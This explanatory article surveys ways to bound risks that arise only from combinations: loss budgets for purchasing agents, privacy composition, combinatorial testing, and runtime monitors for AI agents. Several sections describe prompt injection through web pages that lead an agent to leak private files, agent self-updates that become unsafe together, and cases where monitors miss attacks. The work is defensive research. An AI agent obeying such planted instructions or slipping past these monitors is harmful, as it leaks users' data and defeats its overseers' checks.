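A shared running total avoids this loss because it allows any request that still fits within the limit. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulate 50 AI agents that buy supplies for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates up to $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day. Then a price alert gives all the agents a reason to buy at once.

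When the only rules were a cap on each order and a limit on how often each agent could buy, the agents followed them but still exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same company limit, the factor was 48. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then added a ledger that reserves a charge for each order before it goes out and rejects any order that would take the total over the limit. With the ledger in place, no run exceeded the limit.

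Fixed shares would have worked badly here. Each of the 50 agents would get $5,000, but the ledger charges about $7,800 for a typical $15,000 order, so more than half of all orders would be refused even on a quiet day.

The ledger has its own drawbacks. The company loses a quarter of an order's value on average, but the ledger counts 52 percent against the limit, enough to cover the loss in all but the worst 5 percent of cases. When the ledger is full, actual losses therefore average only about half the limit. Only 14 percent of the orders prompted by the alert went through, and once they had used up the budget, later orders had to wait for the next period.

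The ledger also depends on accurate charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved them, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs. In another test, the alert also cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 percent for every order placed during the rush. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs, while the ledger still showed a safe total. Stopping all purchases when losses reach the limit doesn't work well either, because agents can place more orders before news of the losses arrives. In one test, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

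*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a running total of risk within a single agent's task. The program uses rules and a language model to score each step's risk, and subtracts the score from a budget for the whole task. Before each step, it samples possible outcomes and checks whether their average risk, weighted toward the worst outcomes, fits within the remaining budget. In tests with Llama3-70B, attackers who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded 14 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent with no defense and 34.5 percent against the best of three other defenses.

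These results don't show how much the shared budget contributed, because the program also scores risk differently from the other defenses. Its scores aren't probabilities, so staying within the budget doesn't correspond to any known chance of harm.

### How privacy losses add up

The best-developed rules for adding up small risks come from differential privacy, which deals with releasing statistics from confidential data. An office's average salary may reveal little about anyone, but if the office publishes the average and the number of staff both before and after one person leaves, anyone can calculate her salary exactly.

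To prevent this, the data's owner adds random noise to each answer. The privacy loss has a precise measure, written ε (epsilon). In its simplest form, a release is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person and any possible result,

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. For ε = 0.1, one probability can be at most 1.105 times the other. Someone who thought it equally likely that her data was in or out could become at most 52.5 percent sure.

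The basic composition rule adds the epsilons, so 100 releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 10. That guarantee is almost worthless, because it allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

A better rule, called advanced composition, uses the fact that the results of different releases partly cancel out. One result may make it seem more likely that her data is included, and the next may make it seem less likely. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the formula for k releases:

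ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ (delta) is a small probability that the rule allows for exceptional results. The first term covers random variation, which grows only with the square root of k, and the second covers the average loss. For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, the terms are 5.26 and 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. With these values of ε and δ, the advanced rule gives a lower total than simple addition only for 35 or more releases.

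*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact worst case, which for these 100 releases is about 4.8. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) explains that this is possible because one kind of release is at least as bad as every other with the same ε and δ, so only that kind has to be analyzed. Even a total of 4.8 allows one probability to be about 120 times the other, so an owner who wants strong protection still has to add more noise or release less.

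### When people choose the next release as they go

An analyst often looks at one answer before deciding how much privacy loss to allow for the next. A privacy filter is a program that tracks this loss and stops the releases before they exceed a budget. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, note that adding up the epsilons remains valid in this setting, but they prove that more exact accounting generally does not. An analyst who chooses each release based on earlier answers can exceed the budget even though the calculated total stays within it at every step. They show that this excess is limited for a common kind of budget.

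A filter could also use the answers themselves, since some answers reveal less than the worst case. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, construct cases where this allows arbitrarily more releases under the same guarantee. But they warn that some natural stopping rules of this kind fail to protect privacy, because the stopping time depends on the answers and can reveal information too.

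### What a reliable total requires

Privacy accounting needs a measure of privacy loss, a proved rule for adding up losses, and a complete record of releases. The data owner can calculate the loss, ε, from the noise added to the statistics, and theorems provide the rule, but the record is often the weak point. If two departments release statistics about the same people and each spends a budget of ε = 1, the total can reach 2, although each department's records show only 1.

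The shared circuit meets all three requirements, because a meter on the common wire measures the total directly. The purchasing agents have a complete ledger in the simulation, but its entries are estimates, and a single event can make many of them wrong at once.

When harm comes from combining abilities, there may be no suitable quantity to add up. Suppose a clerk who can both register suppliers and approve payments could steal money, and one who can both write software and release it to customers could plant a virus. Every other pair of these four permissions is harmless. An administrator might try to give each permission a number of risk points and set a limit L that only the totals for the two dangerous pairs exceed.

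No choice of points can forbid both dangerous pairs and still allow every harmless one. Each dangerous pair must total more than L points, and the two pairs together contain all four permissions, so the four must total more than 2L. But registering suppliers and writing software is a harmless pair, and so is approving payments and releasing software. Each of these pairs can total at most L points, and together they also contain all four permissions, so the four can total at most 2L.

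## Testing combinations that cannot be proved safe

When engineers have no proof to rely on and no total to track, they can still test combinations. There are usually too many to test them all. Ten on/off settings, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. But six tests are enough to try every pair of settings in all four ways, and about 13 are enough to try every group of three in all eight ways, because each test covers 45 pairs and 120 triples at once.

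### Building a covering array by hand

A covering array is a table with one row per test and one column per setting. It has strength t if, for every choice of t columns, each possible combination of their values appears in at least one row. Running the rows as tests is called t-way testing.

Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and Lower Bounds for Binary Covering Arrays*, describe a construction that gives the six tests for ten settings:

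1. Turn every setting on in test 1.
2. Turn each setting on in exactly two of the other five tests, and never use the same two tests for two settings. There are ten ways to choose two tests from five, one for each setting.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
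| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The settings in any two columns are both on in test 1. Each is also on in a test where the other is off, because the two don't share both of their other tests. Together they are on in at most four of tests 2 to 6, so both are off in at least one of those five.

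The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of settings. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) gives the exact formula for covering every pair of on-off settings. Five tests are enough for up to four settings, six for up to ten, and eight for up to 35, so eight tests cover every pair of the office's 30 possible permissions.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a 13-test array that covers all triples of ten settings. Choi and colleagues describe a 12-test array for 11 settings, and dropping one column adapts it to ten, so 12 tests are enough. Nobody has a general formula for the smallest array. Hiess and Kampel needed a computation of almost 512 days to help prove that 17 tests can't cover all triples of 17 settings.

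Most engineers don't need the smallest array, so they use programs that quickly produce a slightly larger one. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) explains a method that starts with every combination of values for the first t settings. It then adds one setting at a time, choosing values that cover as many missing combinations as possible, and adds new tests for any that are still missing.

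A pairwise array can miss a danger that arises only from a combination of three values. Suppose setting A lets the office assistant read private files, B lets it send messages, and C makes it ask its user before sending anything. A leak can happen only when A and B are on and C is off. None of the six tests includes this combination, because A and B are both on only in tests 1 and 2, where C is also on.

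Test 1 turns everything on, including safeguards such as C, so it can miss sets that are dangerous only when a safeguard is off. If every setting only added abilities, test 1 would be a sensible first test because it would contain every dangerous set at once.

### How many factors a failure needs

A covering array of strength t is certain to include a dangerous combination only if the danger depends on at most t particular values. The method therefore relies on dangerous interactions involving few factors.

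Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary software written decades ago. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counts how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a NASA scientific database. It compares the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Bryce and colleagues add figures for network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

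| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. Pairwise tests could have triggered 97 percent of the medical device failures but only 62 percent of those in network security, so a team can't assume that testing pairs is enough. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest covering groups of four to six factors, depending on how reliable the software has to be. This requires many tests when settings have many values. For 20 settings with ten values each, they estimate that covering all groups of four could take 20,000 tests, though that is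 still far fewer than the 10²⁰ possible configurations.

These data probably make failures look simpler than they are. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions is hard to reproduce, so it is more likely to be among the unexplained recalls or to have gone unnoticed. The 2004 paper also warns that the method may work less well for software whose behavior depends on complex sequences of events, which is true of most AI agents. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, still recommends covering groups of four to six. It cites studies in which such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but says they are not guaranteed to find all defects.

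*TestifAI* (2026) describes how testers of deep learning systems also assume that most failures need only a few disturbances, and use covering arrays to choose which combinations to test. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) provide one of the few large data sets that can test this assumption. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs and altered the photograph, the question or both. There were five ways to alter the photograph, such as blurring it, and five ways to alter the question, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 40 tests with one alteration and 400 with both. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only some letters in the question were garbled, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

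The two Qwen models in the study failed at least one joint test on 26 to 29 percent of the questions where they had passed the original version and all 40 single tests. They failed fewer than 0.6 percent of the joint tests on these questions, so an average over all tests would have hidden how many questions were vulnerable.

The number of factors these failures needed depends on what counts as a factor, so a claim that failures involve few factors means little without that definition. If the altered photograph and the altered question are two factors with 20 values each, a pairwise array needs all 400 joint tests. If the kinds and strengths of the alterations are four separate factors, 25 tests cover every pair of values, but on average such arrays found only 53 to 57 percent of the vulnerable questions. Many failures needed a particular kind and strength of blur combined with a particular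 kind and strength of garbling.

### Updates that pass alone and fail together

Zhang and colleagues tested how often approving updates one at a time goes wrong. They took existing methods that let an agent revise its own memory, prompts, skills and tools from experience, put the results in one shared harness, and ran it with Qwen3-32B. They planted no malicious instructions. The requests were ordinary, and the updates came from ordinary attempts to improve the agent.

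For each request and each chosen pair of updates to different parts of the harness, they ran a panel of four configurations:

| First update | Second update | Requirement to count the panel |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | safe |
| on | off | safe, and the agent still does its task |
| off | on | safe, and the agent still does its task |
| on | on | none; this is the outcome under test |

A panel counts only if it meets the first three requirements. If one update causes a violation by itself, a violation with both is not evidence that combining them is unsafe, and checking each update separately would have caught the problem. If an update stops the agent from doing its job, nobody would have approved it. Among the remaining panels, the failure rate measures how often two updates that deserve approval separately are unsafe together.

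Zhang and colleagues fixed the list of panels before they looked at any joint results, so they couldn't favor pairs that failed. Besides using a safety label, they examined the tool calls and other actions for evidence that the violation arose only with both updates in place.

| Set of test tasks | Panels run | Panels that count | Joint failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% | 9–20% |
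| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 2–52% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% | 0.9–2.4% |

The intervals come from the standard exact formula for proportions, which treats each panel as an independent trial. The 2 failures in 11 panels confirm that such failures exist, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent, so we still know almost nothing about how common they are.

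For three updates, a panel needs eight configurations: none, each update alone, each of the three pairs, and all three. A panel counts only if the first seven are safe and the agent still does its task. The team found 15 failures in 138 such panels on AgentDojo (10.9 percent) and 3 in 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5 percent). Testers who had tried every pair would have approved all 18 failing sets. Agent-SafetyBench yielded only nine triples that met the conditions, too few to be worth analyzing. The experiment didn't cover sets of four.

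The rates don't transfer to other systems. All 600 AgentDojo panels use variants of a single request to calculate a refund. They also include the same new tool, paired with either one memory update or one of nine prompt updates. One bad interaction with that tool could account for many of the 22 failures, so the real uncertainty is wider than 9 to 20 percent.

Agent Security Bench is more varied, with ten agents in fields such as law and medicine. Each agent gained one tool that could take a consequential action that none of the 47 tasks authorized. The failure rate was about a ninth of AgentDojo's. The team had already screened these updates on other tasks and rejected 61 of 235 packages, which may be why 91 percent of the panels counted, compared with 26 percent on AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues say they aren't estimating how common such failures are in deployed systems. Their experiment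 is better read as evidence that such failures can occur, and it is fairly convincing for pairs.

### What a clean record still allows

Suppose all 157 AgentDojo panels had passed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 157 passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵⁷. This chance is 5 percent when p is 1.9 percent, so a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent. In general, n passes with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in 10,000 uses, a team needs about 30,000 passes with no failures.

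The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the system will face. The rows of a covering array don't meet these assumptions, because engineers choose them to cover combinations regardless of how often they occur. Passing every row shows that the system handled each t-way combination at least once, but it doesn't establish that the failure rate is below a given level.

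Testing a combination at least once is weak evidence of safety with a language model, because the same configuration can behave differently on the next run. If a dangerous combination causes harm in 10 percent of runs, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm.

### Telling an interaction from chance

Random variation can also produce false discoveries. Suppose one update makes an agent misbehave in 5 percent of runs, another does so in a different 5 percent, and neither affects the other. With both in place, the agent misbehaves in

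1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 percent

of runs. If testers run each configuration once, both updates will usually pass alone, and about one panel in ten that counts will then fail with both. Every one of these would look like a compositional failure, although the two risks have merely added up.

Zhang and colleagues don't report running any configuration more than once. Their inspection of the tool calls makes chance a less likely cause, particularly where a violation plainly involved something from both updates. But if one update can occasionally cause the same violation alone, a single safe run won't reveal it. Their 14 percent isn't far above the 10 percent in this made-up example, so repeated runs would have been worthwhile.

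To confirm an interaction, testers can rerun all four configurations and compare the joint failure rate with the rate that the two separate risks would produce. A large effect takes few runs to detect. Suppose the agent fails in all five runs with both updates and in none of five with only the first. If adding the second update made no difference, the chance of a split this lopsided would be 1 in 252. Testers then make the same comparison with only the second update.

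Detecting small effects takes many more runs. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing the drop. This is about right if the agent's earlier success rate is known to be 90 percent. If testers have to measure both the old and new rates, they need around 220 runs of each configuration. Even at 100 runs per scenario, a suite of 50 scenarios takes 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj estimates would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on leading models.

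Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when the runs so far don't support either. Testers can also use a sequential test, which evaluates the results after each run and stops when they are clear enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78 percent.

Searching hundreds of panels for failures will also turn up some flukes, so failures have to be confirmed with new runs. Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models. About 90 percent recurred, while only 0.3 to 0.6 percent of comparable passing tests turned into failures. Their models always chose the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness. Results will probably be less repeatable for agents that sample their words and take many steps.

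### Choosing tests on a budget

Repeated runs compete for money with untried combinations, whose number grows quickly. Suppose a harness has three types of component, with a, b and c stored versions (Zhang and colleagues call them states), and a combination takes at most one state from each type. By their formula, the number of combinations that involve at least two types is

ab + ac + bc + abc

With 20 states of each type, there are 1,200 pairs and 8,000 triples, or 9,200 combinations in all. One new state adds (1 + 20)(1 + 20) − 1 = 440 more. Testing each new combination once on each of 60 requests would take 26,400 runs after a single update. The formula also leaves out combinations within one type, such as two memories that are harmful only together. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exhaustive checks are impractical, and propose a monitor that checks combinations as the agent uses them.

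Covering arrays save the most tests when there are many settings with few values each, such as on-off settings, so they help less here. An array can still cover all 1,200 pairs in 400 tests. If the states of each type are numbered from 0 to 19, the test for memory i and prompt j uses the tool whose number is the remainder of i + j after division by 20. Each test then covers three pairs, and no pair appears twice. But covering all 8,000 triples takes 8,000 tests, because a test with three components contains only one triple.

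When it isn't possible to run the whole array, the order of the tests matters. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) examines this problem. Wan and Wang compared several ways to choose tests for questions that had passed all the single tests. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that 25 joint tests per question found in the two Qwen models.

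| How testers chose the 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models first | about 80% |

With ten tests, choosing combinations from the record of other models found about 70 percent, compared with about 30 percent for choosing the strongest alterations. With 200 tests, the methods performed about equally well. Building the record from scratch takes 327,000 to 420,000 model calls, so this approach suits teams that already have results from earlier models. Strong alterations alone are a poor basis for approval, because 11 to 14 percent of the questions that passed all the single tests and all 25 joint tests at maximum strength still failed at some other combination.

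A safety team with no record of earlier failures can instead use a hazard analysis to decide which settings to test most thoroughly. ACTS, NIST's free tool for building arrays, can cover some settings more thoroughly than others. For the office assistant, the analysis connects file access, web access, sending and confirmation to leaks, so a team could cover every combination of those four and only pairs among the other settings. It can then spend the remaining money on repeated runs of the combinations that would do the most harm.

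When a test fails, the team must find which combination caused the failure. A failure in test 2 of the array above could come from any of its 45 pairs of values or from a larger group. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes locating arrays, which include enough extra tests that different combinations produce different patterns of failed tests. Without a locating array, testers can use the same removal procedure as for minimal unsafe sets, returning one setting at a time to its safe value. With an AI agent, each step takes several runs, because a single pass could be luck.

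## Checking combinations while an AI agent runs

An AI agent creates new combinations as it works, because the model chooses each tool after reading the result of the last one. An office assistant that can read private files, open web pages and send messages will mostly use these abilities harmlessly, for example to look up a train time or summarize a contract. It can leak private data only if a particular web page, file and recipient are combined in one task. Anyone who sets permissions in advance has to allow or refuse the three abilities as a set, but a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action just before it happens, can allow all three and block only the harmful message.

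### One call or the whole run

The simplest monitor checks each tool call separately. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to find a certain file and send it to a stranger.

| Call | What the call contains | What the assistant has already read |
|---|---|---|
| Open a web page | an ordinary address | nothing |
| Open a file | a file the user may read | an outsider's text |
| Send a message | a valid address and some text | an outsider's text and a private file |

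Nothing in the middle column looks wrong, so a check of single calls would allow the message. A check of the whole run can stop it because it also uses the last column.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) constructed four runs that break a rule although every call in them also occurs in a permitted run. The agent pays a refund before checking the policy, edits a file after a money-laundering check has frozen it, makes a third transfer when the limit is two, or reads untrusted text and then sends something without asking again. Checking each call separately cannot catch any of these, but their monitor caught all four and accepted the permitted runs. There is also evidence that such cases matter in practice. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026)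 cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications, where 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when several tools ran.

A monitor that sees the full history can still act too late if a single tool call both reads and sends data. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it to an outsider in one call. The history contains nothing confidential before the call, so the monitor has to add the data the tool is about to read to the history before deciding whether to allow the call.

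Some monitors use a language model as the judge, and a judge that is good at whole runs may be worse at single steps. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its judge correctly judged 84.8 percent of single steps and 83.0 percent of whole runs. Another judge, AgentDoG, did better on whole runs than the model its developers started from, but worse on single steps.

### Merging the policies of all the tools

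Schneider's team, at Microsoft, begins before the agent does anything. Every tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data can be (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether that data may leave the organization, whether the tool sends data out, which network zones it may run in, how long a session may last, and which security controls apply. When an agent requests a set of tools, a program merges their policies in four steps:

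1. It rejects the set if two policies flatly contradict each other, as when one forbids sending data outside and another requires the public internet.
2. For each security control, it keeps the strictest setting that any tool has.
3. It gives the whole session the highest sensitivity of any tool, applies any ban on sending data out to every tool, and keeps only the zones that all tools share. It rejects the set if no zone is left, or if the tools handle confidential data and one of them sends data out.
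4. It rejects the set if the merged data flow breaks a control that is set to "deny".

The third step finds conflicts that checking pairs would miss. For example, if one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair has a zone in common, but there is no zone where all three may run.

Adding a tool can never loosen the merged policy, because every merge takes a maximum, a minimum or an intersection. For any a and b, max(a, b) ≥ a and min(a, b) ≤ a, and every zone common to two sets is in the first. A program can therefore merge each new tool's policy with the existing result instead of starting over. But adding a tool can't make a rejected set acceptable, even if the tool removes private details from messages.

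Schneider and colleagues tested every pair and triple of 16 policies covering 32 tools. They used a strict mode, where every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the set, and a looser mode without that requirement.

| Mode | Pairs rejected | Triples rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 535 of 560 (95.5%) |
| Looser | 51 of 120 (42.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |

These figures don't measure how much danger the program prevents. The strict mode accepts only tools with the same sensitivity level, so its rejection rate depends mainly on how the 16 policies are spread across the levels. Both modes reject every combination that includes the e-mail policy, because that policy sends internal data out but also includes a control that forbids doing so. The fourth step, applied literally, would reject the e-mail tool even on its own.

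Suppose the office assistant sends its messages through the catalog's chat tool instead. The program then accepts five of the seven sets of permissions that were safe in the original example. It rejects private files with web access and private files with messages. This is stricter than the original example required, but both pairs can leak data in other ways, the first through a web address and the second through a message to the wrong colleague.

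In the second stage, the program tracks what the agent actually reads. Each document has its own sensitivity label, and the session takes the highest label so far and never lowers it. If the session contains data that may not leave and the agent calls a tool that sends data out, the program ends the session. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with three runs:

- An agent reads public documents, queries a product catalog, runs a script and posts a summary to a chat channel. It finishes normally.
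- An agent does similar work but also looks up salaries. The program blocks its later upload to the cloud.
- An agent opens a restricted legal memo first. The program blocks its next call to an outside service.

The first stage, however, would have prevented all of these agents from starting, because each has a tool that can handle confidential data and a tool that sends data out. Even the harmless agent that read only public material would have been blocked, because the merged policy treats each tool as if it will always open the most sensitive data it may handle. To let that agent run, an organization would need narrower tools, such as a reader limited to public documents, or would have to rely on the second stage alone.

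Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that people can correct a wrong rejection but can't undo a leak. That is a good argument for any one decision. But developers already have an incentive to write looser policies, as the team notes, and frequent rejections give them another.

### How labels spread

Labels that only get stricter gradually make an agent less useful, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced sensitive data, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. When five agents passed everything through a central coordinator, about 5 percentage points more of the calls ended up sensitive than when the agents communicated directly. Direct communication reduced the spread but couldn't stop it, so they conclude that people also need controlled ways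 to remove labels.

One way to limit the spread is to label each piece of data instead of the whole session. In an example from *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and e-mails the summary. Every value carries a list of the places it may still go, and a combined value may go only to places on all the lists. If salaries may appear only on the user's screen, the agent can display the summary but can't e-mail it.

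The separation is imperfect, because nobody can tell which of a language model's inputs influenced a particular sentence. ChainCaps therefore applies the restrictions on everything the model has read to whatever it writes next. On 82 tasks with five models, it cut the attack success rate from 25–68 percent to 0–4.8 percent, and the agents still completed 96–100 percent of the harmless tasks.

Kravchenko's team has a temporary copy of the main agent read risky material, so the main agent's labels stay unchanged. The copy can answer only in a fixed form, such as one item from a list, although a malicious page could still make it choose the wrong item. Agents with this protection completed 64.2 to 91 percent of their tasks, depending on the test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. If those runs were independent, the true attack success rate could still be about 0.2 percent.

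### Contracts on the sequence of calls

Sensitivity labels can't express a rule such as "get approval before paying a refund". Xiao and colleagues write such rules as assume-guarantee contracts. Their software, ContrAgent, tracks each contract as the agent makes calls and assigns it one of three states:

- **Idle:** the assumption has failed permanently, so the guarantee no longer applies.
- **Active:** neither the assumption nor the guarantee has failed permanently, though the agent may still have a duty to carry out.
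- **Failed:** the guarantee has failed permanently, and the assumption hasn't.

In one example, a contract requires the agent to get approval before any refund and limits each refund to $42. The contract stays active while the agent looks up the order and gets approval. If the agent then proposes a $50 refund, the contract fails and the monitor blocks the call. The monitor also deletes the rejected call from its record and tells the agent what was wrong, so the agent can propose $40 instead.

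If a contract requires a confirmation after every refund, it can't fail during the run, because the agent could still send the confirmation. At the end of the run, the monitor reminds the agent and marks the contract as failed if the agent still doesn't confirm.

A contract could forbid the office assistant from sending messages after it opens a web page until the user confirms. The assistant could then keep all three permissions, but it would occasionally have to ask the user.

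Before the agent starts, ContrAgent also checks the contracts for conflicts by testing whether at least one run could satisfy them all. This is only a consistency check, like the one the unbuildable microwave oven passed, so the agent could still end up with no permitted call partway through a task.

Xiao and colleagues tested customer-service agents that used an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Company policy permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

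| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks avoided | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the agent avoided 45 percent of forbidden tasks when the policy was in its prompt, but 98 percent with contracts, which don't depend on the agent's ability to follow instructions.

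The contracts caught only 75 percent of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. They caught 55 percent of the 95 runs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the 98 percent in the live test. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't contain. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software.

They also replayed recorded attacks on 22 models from the AgentDojo benchmark. The contracts cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent and wrongly interfered with 0.8 percent of legitimate work. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some only changed its written answer, which a tool-call monitor doesn't check.

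### Choosing the cheapest repair

Blocking a call is often more drastic than necessary. The shield in *Unsafe Only in Combination*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, searches for the smallest change that makes the call safe. It represents each dangerous combination of capabilities as a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of items, and gives each hyperedge a weight.

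Suppose the office assistant can also make payments, and it has just read an outsider's text. Two combinations are now dangerous, the text with private data and an outgoing message, and the text with a payment. With made-up costs, the possible repairs are:

| Repair | Cost | Makes the message safe | Makes the payment safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before sending | 3 | yes | no |
| Ask the user before paying | 3 | no | yes |
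| Remove the outsider's text | 5 | yes | yes |

If the assistant will only send a message, asking the user has the lowest penalty. If it will take both actions, removing the text has a penalty of 5, compared with 6 for handling each danger separately.

To find out how dangerous a combination is, the paper turns existing benchmarks into matched versions with different capabilities present. This makes it possible to separate the risk of the whole combination from the risk of its parts. If r is the attack success rate with the capabilities listed, the standard measure for three capabilities is

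r(A, B, C) − r(A, B) − r(A, C) − r(B, C) + r(A) + r(B) + r(C) − r(none)

For example, if attacks succeed 30 percent of the time with all three capabilities, 2 percent with each pair, and never with fewer, the three-way interaction is 30 − (3 × 2) = 24 percentage points.

Across three benchmarks, the shield reduced the attack success rate from 27.03 to 1.18 percent. On tasks that depend on context, it also preserved more usefulness than defenses that track data flow. An average over three benchmarks can hide a weaker result on one, and an attacker who has studied the shield may succeed more often.

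### Checking only the combinations in use

A fixed list of dangerous combinations becomes outdated when an agent revises its own memory, prompts, skills and tools. Zhang and colleagues found 43 pairs of updates that were unsafe only when combined, and built a monitor that extends its list after every update. It stores each version of a component as a point in a hypergraph and each possible interaction as a hyperedge.

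When an update arrives, the program finds the existing components within three steps of those involved in the update. It proposes combinations of the new version with these neighbors, and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the implausible ones.

While the agent runs, the program records which components are active in the current decision. Each time another component becomes active, the program looks only at the combinations that include it. If all the components in one of those combinations are active, a separate safety checker evaluates the agent's next action and can stop it.

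If the monitor has linked the two updates that together gave Bob access to a stored bank account, a task that never retrieves the account doesn't trigger a check of the combination. When Bob asks for something that involves the account, both updates are active, and the checker judges the action before it happens.

Zhang and colleagues compared this monitor with three alternatives on the same pairs of individually safe updates. The first, an exhaustive check, runs the safety checker on every action. The second, SHE, retests the whole harness after each update. The third, HarnessLens, retests only the changes that seem relevant to the agent's behavior.

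| Test set and method | Failures left | Task success | Actions checked | Test runs per update | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDojo, 157 pairs** | | | | | |
| No check | 22 | – | – | – | – |
| Exhaustive | 1 | 58.6% | 100% | – | 103.9 |
| SHE | 6 | 57.3% | – | 1,200 | 77.1 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 52.9% | – | 114 | 33.8 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 59.2% | 33.6% | 82 | 32.5 |
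| **Agent-SafetyBench, 11 pairs** | | | | | |
| No check | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Exhaustive | 0 | 45.5% | 100% | – | 139.5 |
| SHE | 1 | 45.5% | – | 360 | 137.8 |
| HarnessLens | 1 | 36.4% | – | 320 | 30.2 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 0 | 54.5% | 20.1% | 185 | 28.1 |
| **Agent Security Bench, 1,243 pairs** | | | | | |
| No check | 19 | – | – | – | – |
| Exhaustive | 0 | 62.8% | 100% | – | 80.5 |
| SHE | 5 | 61.1% | – | 260 | 98.0 |
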